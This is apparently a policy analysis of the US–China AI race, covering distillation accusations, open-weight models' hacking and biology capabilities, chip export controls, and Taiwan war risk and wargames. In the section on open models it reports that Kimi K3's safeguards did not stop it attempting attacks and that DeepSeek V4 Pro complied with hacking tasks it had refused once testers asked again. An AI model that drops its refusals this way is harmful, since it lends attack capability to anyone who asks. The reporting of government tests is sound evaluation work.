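In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid their locations by using pools of shared accounts and resellers known as transfer stations.

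China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American companies on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). But most Chinese developers publish their models' weights for others to use, while the American companies forbid rivals from training on their models' answers. Using false accounts to get around that ban is different from studying a published model.

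Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objected that the agencies had offered no evidence. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Other evidence makes the general accusation more credible. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Large-scale distillation therefore seems likely, but the public evidence does not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

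The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, and the American export order kept it switched off for more than two of those weeks. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them.

Distillation by itself helps only the company that does it, but third parties also benefit if the company publishes the resulting model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Anyone can then use some of the capabilities that an American developer keeps on its own servers, without the developer's safeguards.

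Conventional theft can spread knowledge that is less usable. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. The files described the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres, so they are of little use to anyone without thousands of chips. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, but AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges. The Justice Department is appealing.

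### Earlier and cheaper copies

Even if nobody stole anything, faster progress at the frontier would let others have the same abilities sooner. Suppose that without a race, the best closed models would learn to carry out a dangerous cyberattack in month 24, and open-weight models would follow eight months later. Anyone could then have the ability in month 32. If racing gets closed models there by month 18 and copying cuts the delay to five months, anyone could have it in month 23.

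Six of the nine months lost come from the faster frontier and three from the shorter delay. The shorter delay also gives defenders less time to repair software with the help of the best closed models. A slower frontier would postpone the danger, but it would not lengthen that period.

AI capabilities also get cheaper. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, roughly halving every three months. In AISI's hacking tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Competition between American companies would have cut prices even without a Chinese rival, but Chinese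 developers have made the cheapest models much cheaper.

### What open models let outsiders do

Government tests provide the best evidence about AI models' hacking ability. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

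An outsider with Kimi K3 has a tool that, once it has initial access, can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network without human help. No open-weight model is known to have done this before 2026. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's shorter tasks but complied when the testers asked again.

These results measure what a model can do, not how many people have used it to do harm. Nobody can monitor every copy of an open model for misuse, whereas the developer of a closed model can watch for it, as Anthropic did when it found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

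The evidence on biology is mixed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models scored 55% to 61% on a test of practical virology problems, while leading human experts averaged 22% on portions of it. But in a study by Active Site, an American non-profit, 153 people with little biology experience attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and those who used AI did not do significantly better than those who had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

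The trial used models from mid-2025, which the best open-weight models had probably matched by mid-2026, so it suggests that open models gave most novices little practical help with biology up to then. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and it can't show how much the models would help a trained biologist.

AI may matter more when it adds to skills that armed groups already have. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They write that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. They expect AI to make terrorist attacks more likely to succeed, but they assume terrorists will get capable systems and do not estimate when.

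### Benefits of wider access

Open models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Many of these companies profit from open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their point.

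Users outside the two countries have another reason to want open models. In June 2026, an American order ended their access to Anthropic's two strongest models overnight, which could not have happened if the weights had been on their own computers. Many Americans rely on open models too. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*.

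A fair estimate of the net harm from spread would subtract these benefits. For most models, the benefits probably outweigh the harm, since a model that can translate or write ordinary software adds little to what criminals can already do. The case against publication is strong only for models with abilities that attackers could use before defenders were ready.

### How rivals spread nuclear technology and then restricted it

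The United States and the Soviet Union also competed for friends by sharing nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing it for peaceful uses, and American companies and agencies later supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries. The Soviet Union began its own programme in 1955 and later built a research reactor in North Korea. In 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb. It withdrew the promise two years later, but its help had already sped up China's own work, and China tested a bomb in 1964. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

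Political scientists disagree about how much civilian nuclear aid helped spread nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that nuclear power also makes a country easier to monitor and more vulnerable to sanctions.

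The superpowers eventually decided that they had more to lose from the spread of nuclear weapons than to gain from helping their friends. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. After India's test, they and other suppliers agreed on export rules. In 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, and pressure from several governments stopped it, though South Africa later built six bombs in secret. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes the arrangement as collusion between the two superpowers to keep weaker states from getting the bomb.

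The two countries did all this while adding thousands of warheads to their own arsenals. Even without agreeing to slow down, Washington and Beijing could likewise agree not to spread the most dangerous AI systems. They would need to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and each would have to enforce the rule on its own companies.

Chips resemble nuclear material in some ways, because only a few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Model weights are different because anyone can easily copy a file, whereas a reactor needs fuel and a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. A rule on publishing weights therefore has to work before release, while nuclear exporters could demand inspections even after they had delivered a reactor.

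Collusion would also be awkward for Beijing, which has promised developing countries open access and condemned technological monopolies. Moscow made a similar change of policy when it withdrew nuclear help from China, and this contributed to the break between them. A joint limit might be easier to accept if it covered only a few dangerous models and guaranteed other countries access to the rest, much as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them peaceful nuclear technology.

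### How much of the spread comes from the race

Companies had commercial reasons to publish models before governments took much interest. Lambert and Brand found that the French company Mistral led the field in the period after ChatGPT appeared, followed by Meta. A company that is behind often gives its model away to attract developers, and Chinese start-ups have the same incentive.

American chip controls may have given Chinese developers more reason to publish their models. A developer with too few chips to serve millions of customers can publish its model and let them run it on their own chips. Jin and colleagues looked for such an effect around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Developers they classed as Chinese increased their copying of open-source AI software by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for those they classed as American.

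This is weak evidence that the controls caused Chinese openness. Jin and colleagues inferred each developer's country from the time of day, and the hours they counted as Chinese probably include much of Europe's working day. They also measured the copying of software, not companies' decisions to publish models, and they claim only an association. Both governments had supported open-source AI before the main chip controls.

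| Source of spread | Causes other than the US–China race | What the two countries could change together |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | Trailing companies want users | Require tests before release and withhold the most dangerous models |
| Chip exports | Nvidia wants customers and Gulf states want new industries | Set the same conditions for buyers |
| Distillation and theft | Copying is cheaper than research | Punish their own companies for it |
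| A faster frontier | American companies compete with one another | Slow development in both countries |

A general slowdown would have the widest effect, because nobody can copy an ability that no model yet has. But some of the other measures may be easier to agree on. If China was willing to withhold its most dangerous models in return for the same rule in the United States, the harm from publishing them was avoidable even without a slowdown. The summits of September and November 2026 produced no such rule. Any agreement would also need to include developers elsewhere once they could build models as capable as those it restricted.

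## Economic costs of chip controls and duplicated investment

Racing also costs money. The United States gives up sales to deny China advanced chips, China pays to make chips it could once buy, and both countries may build more data centres than they otherwise would. These costs are easier to estimate than lost safety or trust, but many published figures include spending that was not wasteful or that the two countries would have done anyway.

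### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the rules. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, made weaker versions for China, including the H20. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20.

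The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened the controls by letting companies apply to sell China the stronger H200. One condition capped shipments of each such chip to China at half the number its maker shipped to American users. Nvidia's newest chips stayed banned.

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again, this time on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

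### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, measures the cost of an older kind of control. The Commerce Department lists Chinese companies and institutions that American firms can supply only with a licence or after extra checks. The paper examines the share prices of a company's American suppliers each time the department added a company to its lists.

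One study predicted suppliers' share prices around announcements of export controls, based on how each share had moved with the wider market from 150 to 50 days before the announcement. Across 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, shares fell 2.5% further than predicted from ten days before the announcement to 20 days after it. This came to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. Prices showed no clear fall before the announcements, so investors were probably reacting to the controls.

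The $130 billion is a one-off fall in the companies' market value, not a yearly loss. Company accounts show that the suppliers' revenue then fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, compared with similar firms that also exported to China. Their investment did not change significantly.

The American suppliers did not find new customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years. They also stopped selling to more Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these companies would resell their products or be listed next. The listed Chinese companies coped better, as they replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

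These results are good evidence that controls hurt exporters, but they do not measure the cost of the AI race. The listed companies included Huawei, which Washington accused of breaking sanctions on Iran, and Fujian Jinhua, which it accused of stealing trade secrets. Washington would probably have acted against both even without a race. The share-price data also end in 2022, so they provide little evidence about the country-wide chip rules. The country probably lost less than the suppliers did, because some of the workers the suppliers no longer employed will have found other jobs.

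### Nvidia's lost sales

After the H20 licence rule took effect in 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use and could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter, according to Computer Weekly. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of revenue in the next quarter, Converge Digest reports. Adding the three figures would probably count some chips twice, because the charge covers the cost of chips whose sale price is included in the lost revenue. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) reports a charge of $0.4 billion for H200 chips in the first half of Nvidia's 2027 financial year.

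China once provided up to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. Fortune (2025), The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) report what happened to those sales:

| Quarter | Nvidia's sales of H20 or H200 chips to China |
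|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $4.6 billion, before the licence rule |
| May–July 2025 | None |
| February–April 2026 | None |
| May–July 2026 | Under 1% of $89 billion in data-centre revenue |
| August–October 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| After October 2026 | None planned |

Beijing caused part of this loss. By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. But four years of American controls have given Beijing good reason to want that.

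Nvidia still reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut this revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expected no effect on total revenue. In December she said that most of the affected cloud companies had other customers for the computing power they might have rented to Chinese ones. United Daily News reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%, even after accounting for the rule.

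The two views are compatible if Jefferies counted the sales the rule would block and Kress counted what Nvidia would sell to others instead. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a blocked sale to China costs it little more than the difference between the Chinese buyer's price and the next buyer's. The suppliers in the New York Fed study did not have other buyers waiting, and Nvidia's losses from blocked sales would be much larger if the AI boom ended.

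### Estimates of wider separation

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), estimated the long-run cost of fragmented trade at between 0.2% and 7% of world output. With world output at about $115 trillion, that is $230 billion to $8 trillion a year. The IMF thought technological separation could raise the loss to between 8% and 12% in some countries. An earlier IMF working paper, *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), estimated that dividing the world into separate technological blocs would cost many economies around 5% of output.

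Economists usually calculate such figures with trade models. They start with data on what each country buys from every other, then add a barrier between the blocs, such as a ban on trade in high-technology goods. The model is used to estimate which countries buyers would purchase from instead and at what price. The cost is the fall in real income after buyers have adjusted.

In the simplest models, the result depends on two quantities:

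real income after ÷ real income before = (*h*₁ ÷ *h*₀)^(−1/ε)

Here *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the shares of spending that go to domestic goods before and after the barrier, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between countries when prices change. If the barrier raises the domestic share from 80% to 85%, the country loses 0.6% of its income when ε is 10, 1.2% when it is 5, and 3% when it is 2, so the loss is larger when foreign goods are harder to replace.

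The best AI chips are very hard to replace at first but may become easier to replace as new factories open, so an estimate also depends on how many years it allows for adjustment. Some models include a further loss because countries learn from the technology they trade. If separation slows that learning, productivity falls further behind each year, and an annual loss that starts small can become large.

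The IMF's scenarios cover far more than chips, and many of the barriers in them could arise from disputes over tariffs or Taiwan, so even the 0.2% figure is not an estimate of what the AI race has cost.

### Paying for chips that China could have bought

China's main state fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Half of this money was raised before the October 2022 controls. Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before the AI race, though the controls gave it a stronger reason to pay for one. Local governments and companies have also invested, so the fund's size understates China's total spending.

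Duplicating chip factories costs much less than the total spent on them, because the factories make chips that people use. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, charged 40% to 50% more for its advanced chips than the Taiwanese company TSMC did for similar ones. If Chinese companies pay SMIC $14.5 billion for chips that would have cost $10 billion in Taiwan, the duplication costs China $4.5 billion, plus any subsidy that holds down SMIC's price and any losses from using worse chips.

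American controls also protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia, their strongest competitor. Fortune (2025) reports that shares in the Chinese AI chip company Cambricon rose 15.7% in a day in August 2025, when Nvidia warned that it might be shut out of China's data-centre market. If these companies make good, cheap chips, later buyers will recover part of the cost.

The United States is also paying for duplicate factories. Crosignani and colleagues note that the CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $280 billion, mostly for general scientific research, with only about $53 billion for the chip industry. One purpose of the new American factories is to provide chips if a war cuts off supply from Taiwan, so they would have some value even without an AI race.

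### How much AI investment comes from rivalry with China?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of this money pays for data centres that the companies expect customers to use, though people sometimes quote such totals as the price of the race with China. Kress said in December that cloud companies had contracts worth more than $2.5 trillion still to fulfil. The companies are also competing with one another, in what Fortune (2026) described as a frenzied AI race.

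Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, because many investors thought that cheaper methods would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Their reaction does not suggest that they expected Chinese competition to raise American spending. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet and Amazon had announced larger investment budgets for the year, but they had good commercial reasons to do so.

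No source establishes what share of this investment is due to China. The shares in the table below are assumptions, as are the two rates of loss. A 10% loss means that a dollar invested because of the rivalry produces 10 cents less value than it would have in its best alternative use.

| Assumed share due to rivalry with China | Spending attributed to rivalry | Cost if 10% of its value is lost | Cost if 30% of its value is lost |
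|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36 billion | $4 billion | $11 billion |
| 20% | $145 billion | $15 billion | $44 billion |
| 50% | $363 billion | $36 billion | $109 billion |

The possible cost ranges from $4 billion to $109 billion, although every row starts from the same $725 billion. A share of 50% seems too high given how much of this computing power customers already pay for, but the evidence does not rule out either 5% or 20%. The loss could be negative if rivalry pushed companies to build data centres that proved worth more than the alternatives.

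### What the money may have bought

Supporters of the controls can acknowledge most of these costs and still think the controls are worthwhile. Chinese developers are short of computing power, partly because of the controls. According to Ahmed, the controls and the crackdown on distillation could lengthen the American lead to nine months. If China is unwilling to accept restraint, a longer lead may be worth far more than Nvidia's lost sales.

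The controls have not kept out all the chips they cover. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Leaks on that scale reduce the lead the controls preserve, while exporters who comply still lose sales. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts think tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, and that demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the move to domestic chips.

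Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad restrictions on semiconductor exports could raise American economic welfare. If the model is right, Washington would have a commercial reason to keep some controls even if China accepted limits on AI.

Competition can also produce useful inventions sooner. Chinese developers short of chips had a strong reason to make models that need less computing power, and what users save as a result should be subtracted from the cost of racing.

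### What a restraint agreement would save

| Cost | Would an agreement on AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Chinese civilian companies | Partly, if Washington eased controls in return for verified limits |
| Lost sales to companies that supply the Chinese military | No |
| China's extra spending on its own chips | Only slowly, as Beijing came to trust foreign supplies again |
| American chip factories | Very little, because they also guard against the loss of Taiwan |
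| Data centres built to train larger models than the rival's | Largely, under a cap on training runs |
| Data centres that serve customers | No |

Military controls on chip sales would probably remain even with a limit on training runs, because an army could still use the chips for other purposes. Washington bans sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China because of their possible military uses, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Inspectors could make some sales safer by checking where the chips were and how they were being used, but inspections would also cost money.

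A training cap would also prevent owners from using some expensive chips for the training they bought them to do. Most of these chips could run existing models for customers instead, so the loss would be modest as long as demand stayed high. Neither country could recover what it had already spent on factories, and China would probably keep its factories running in case a later American president restored the chip controls.

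## War risk around Taiwan in wargames and loss estimates

A war over Taiwan would do far more damage than chip controls have. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States opposes any forced change but deliberately leaves open whether it would fight. The dispute is decades older than modern AI, so it is hard to work out how much danger an AI race adds.

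### Why AI competition runs through Taiwan

Most companies that design advanced chips, including Nvidia, pay contract manufacturers to make them. The largest of these by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose share of contract chip sales rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025 (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). Samsung, in second place, had 7.2% in 2025. TSMC's share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

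These percentages describe TSMC rather than Taiwan. They include the company's factories abroad and its older chips, and they rise when TSMC raises its prices. Bloomberg Economics published a better measure of dependence on the island in February 2026, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026). Based on factory capacity in 2024, losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips (which calculate rather than store data) by 62%, and of less advanced ones by 31%.

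New factories elsewhere have begun to reduce this dependence. TSMC's first plant in Arizona mass-produces chips with a 4-nanometre process and plans to add a more advanced 3-nanometre process in 2027, according to CNews' *Заводы TSMC в Европе и в Японии убыточны* (2026). Nvidia, Apple, Google and Microsoft have reportedly booked all of the site's capacity. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD’deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek* reports that TSMC considers the plant comparable to its best Taiwanese plants in technology and efficiency. But the company will keep developing and scaling up its newest processes in Taiwan, where its researchers work closely with the factories and profit margins are higher.

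Arizona therefore gives the United States some protection but cannot yet replace Taiwan. Bloomberg also expects that losing Taiwanese materials and packaging, the step that turns finished chips into usable parts, would disrupt production in other countries.

If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI data centres could keep running on their existing chips but would be hard to expand. Bloomberg estimates that chip stocks would run out within weeks. Industries that use chips directly, such as electronics and cars, account for 5.3% of world output, or almost $6 trillion a year.

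A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them. Taiwan imports most of its energy, and its natural gas would last about ten days in a complete blockade. By the ninth week, electricity production would fall to 20% of normal. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level.

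### How an AI race could lead to war

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. One possible reason is that China could attack Taiwan to cut off the US chip supply. The United States depends on TSMC for the computing power that keeps it ahead, while China is building its own chip industry.

This would be a slow way for China to catch up. If a war stopped American computing power from growing while China's doubled every year, China would need 2.8 years to close a sevenfold gap and four years to close a sixteenfold one, based on the earlier estimates of the American advantage. The real delay would probably be longer, because the United States would still get some chips from Arizona and the war would disrupt Chinese chipmaking too. Such an attack makes little sense against a rival that is months away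 from a decisive advantage, though it might appeal to a government that expects the race to last a decade.

Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would not necessarily help China. Bloomberg notes that Washington might then extend its export controls to the island.

China could instead use a blockade as leverage, and let chips out in return for looser controls or a political settlement. In *Report Launch* (2025), an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, former US Pacific Fleet commander Scott Swift said Beijing could present the operation as a quarantine to enforce Chinese law, for example on making or exporting chips. Chips could therefore provide an excuse for a blockade, though this doesn't show that AI would be the motive.

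Fear of falling behind in AI might matter more once a crisis had begun for some other reason. A Chinese leader who expected American AI to become overwhelming would have less reason to back down and wait, because the United States could not credibly promise not to exploit that advantage later. The United States might also become more willing to fight for Taiwan if it thought that losing the island's chips meant losing the AI race. That willingness could deter a Chinese attack, or turn a local war into one between nuclear powers.

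This seems the most plausible link between racing and war, because it requires only that leaders be less patient in a crisis, not that they start a war for the sake of AI. The evidence for it is mostly theoretical. Chinese leaders may not expect a decisive American lead, and these writers cite no published Chinese document that shows Beijing basing plans for a Taiwan war on such a lead.

### Does dependence on chips deter war?

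The opposite argument is that Taiwan's chips help keep the peace because everyone would suffer without them. Bloomberg Economics made this case in January 2024, in an article that The Day reprinted as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. It estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion and suggested that a loss that large gives Beijing, Washington and Taipei a strong incentive to preserve the status quo, which none of them considers ideal.

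If that is right, chip controls could make war more likely by reducing what China stands to lose. A country that can't buy the best Taiwanese chips loses less if a war shuts the factories that make them. Beijing's reluctance to approve imports of Nvidia's H200 has a similar effect.

Bloomberg estimated in 2024 that a war would reduce China's output by 16.7%, and in 2026 that the loss would be 11%. The two figures are not comparable because Bloomberg changed its data and its trade model between them, so the drop does not confirm that China has become less dependent. Bloomberg's estimate of China's loss in a blockade was 8.9% in both years.

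China also still has a lot to lose. The controls cover advanced chips, but many Chinese factories use ordinary ones. TSMC's plants in Nanjing and Shanghai, which make chips for cars and other products, were its most profitable foreign plants in 2025. Bloomberg expects either a war or a blockade to hurt China's economy more than America's.

It is harder to show that these losses have prevented a war. Bloomberg's 2026 report judges that Beijing probably still considers an all-out attack too risky, but mainly for military reasons. American intervention could defeat an invasion, and failure would be catastrophic for the Communist Party. Swift complained that people often credit deterrence for the absence of a war without investigating whether it was the cause. USIP's *Costly Conflict* adds that nobody knows how much loss Xi Jinping would accept to gain Taiwan.

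The United States is reducing its own dependence too. Bloomberg estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026 but only about a million in 2030, as chip factories open in America and Europe. If other countries depend less on Taiwan, a war would do them less damage, but they may also be less willing to help prevent one. Shared dependence probably makes war somewhat less likely, but the evidence can't separate its effect from that of American military power.

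### What the wargames found

CSIS has run two large sets of wargames about Taiwan. Players make the decisions for each side, and rules based on past battles and weapons tests determine what happens. In the blockade games, for example, each interceptor fired by a destroyer has a 70% chance of stopping an older cruise missile, so the missile has a 9% chance of getting past two.

The games in CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) began with a Chinese invasion in 2026. CSIS played its main scenario three times and changed the assumptions in the other 21 games, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. Some changes favoured China and others favoured its opponents, and in one scenario Taiwan fought alone.

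In the wargames, China usually failed to take Taiwan. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reports that in the main scenario China lost 155 aircraft and 138 ships on average, while the United States lost 270 aircraft and 17 ships. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* puts American deaths at more than 3,000 in three weeks. According to The Washington Times (2023), Taiwan had to keep resisting until American forces arrived for the defence to succeed.

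The second set of games, described in *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), began with a Chinese blockade in 2028. China could do anything from boarding merchant ships to attacking American bases. Taiwan's options ranged from defending only its own waters to fighting alongside American forces that struck the Chinese mainland. In 21 games, CSIS fixed how far each side could escalate and varied how well Taiwan had prepared its energy supplies and shipping. In the other five, players could escalate as they liked.

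| | Invasion games | Blockade games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 24 | 26 |
| Period covered | Usually three to four weeks | Up to 20 weeks |
| Usual result | China failed to conquer Taiwan | American convoys kept Taiwan supplied, often at a huge cost |
| Without American forces | CSIS tested this separately | Chinese submarines and mines sank 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan |
| American losses | 10 to 20 warships and 200 to 400 aircraft | Dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft at the higher levels of violence |

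In one blockade game, the United States escorted convoys while China attacked them at sea. Taiwan's electricity production fell to 35% of its peacetime level before recovering fully. Taiwan and the United States each lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and thousands of people on both sides were killed or injured.

The five games without fixed limits are the most relevant to how a crisis might grow. Players were reluctant to escalate, but they usually answered what they saw as an escalation with a small one of their own. Two of the five games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. These results can't be used to estimate the chance that a real blockade would become a general war, because five games are far too few and the players were not the leaders who would have to decide.

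Neither set of games varied whether China or the United States was worried about losing an AI race. CSIS assumed that China had already decided to invade or blockade Taiwan, and suggested that a blockade might result from a long-held plan, pressure at home, or a provocation by Taiwan. The games therefore illustrate the possible losses from a war but don't test whether an AI race would cause one.

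Players in the Intelligence Rising games sometimes fought over Taiwan during an AI race, but there were no games without a race for comparison. A better test would put many groups of players through the same Taiwan crisis. Half of the Chinese teams would read that American AI was about to gain a decisive advantage, and the other half that the two countries were level. If the first half went to war more often, that would be evidence that fear of falling behind makes war more likely in a crisis, at least among players.

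### What a war would cost the world economy

In a 2026 report, Bloomberg slightly raised its estimate of the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China, to $10.6 trillion. That is 9.6% of world output, more than the world lost in the financial crisis of 2007–09 or the Covid-19 pandemic.

Bloomberg's estimate combined three kinds of loss, starting with chips. It assumed that in a war the world would lose Taiwan's chip production and China would stop exporting its own chips. Outside China, production would fall by 75% in advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 65% in other industries that use chips. Bloomberg then used data on what industries buy from one another to estimate the wider effects, such as lower demand for metal when factories make fewer cars.

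Next, Bloomberg added the loss of trade. It assumed that trade between the United States and China would stop, that America's allies would put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and that fighting would disrupt Asian ports. If an industry faced a chip shortage and lost exports, Bloomberg counted only the larger effect. Finally, it estimated the damage from panic in financial markets, which it assumed would be about as severe as after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

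Bloomberg also modelled a year-long blockade and a less serious rise in tensions. The dollar figures for these two scenarios follow from its percentages:

| Fall in output in the first year | World | China | United States | Approximate world cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | $10.6 trillion |
| Blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | $5.9 trillion |
| Higher tensions | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | $0.2 trillion |

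Bloomberg considers higher tensions the most likely of its five scenarios, which also include no change and a lasting peace between China and Taiwan. It gives a full blockade a low probability.

The estimated cost of a war depends heavily on the assumptions. Bloomberg assumes a full year of war for simplicity, though it thinks a few months is plausible. Stockpiles could also reduce the damage. But if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15% of its output. The estimate also excludes Chinese restrictions on critical minerals and the possibility that a collapse in AI investment would cause a worse financial crash.

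In Bloomberg's scenario, the war stays in Asia and no nuclear weapons are used. CSIS also excluded nuclear weapons from its blockade games. Neither is a good guide to the worst case, and no figure for lost output includes the value of the lives lost in a war.

Other writers often repeat the $10 trillion figure, as the USIP article does, without adding independent support for it. The estimate is best read as a rough indication that a long war would cost trillions of dollars.

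### What an added risk of war would cost

If a war over Taiwan would cost $10 trillion, each percentage point added to its probability raises the expected loss by $100 billion. That is close to the highest figure in the earlier calculation of wasted AI investment.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious crisis over Taiwan in the next ten years, and that a war would cost $10 trillion. Without an AI race, a crisis would have a 10% chance of leading to war, so the overall chance of war would be 2%. If fear of falling behind raised that 10% to 15%, the overall chance of war would be 3% and the expected loss would rise by $100 billion. If racing also raised the chance of a crisis to 25%, the overall chance of war would be 3.75% and the expected loss would be $175 billion higher than without a race.

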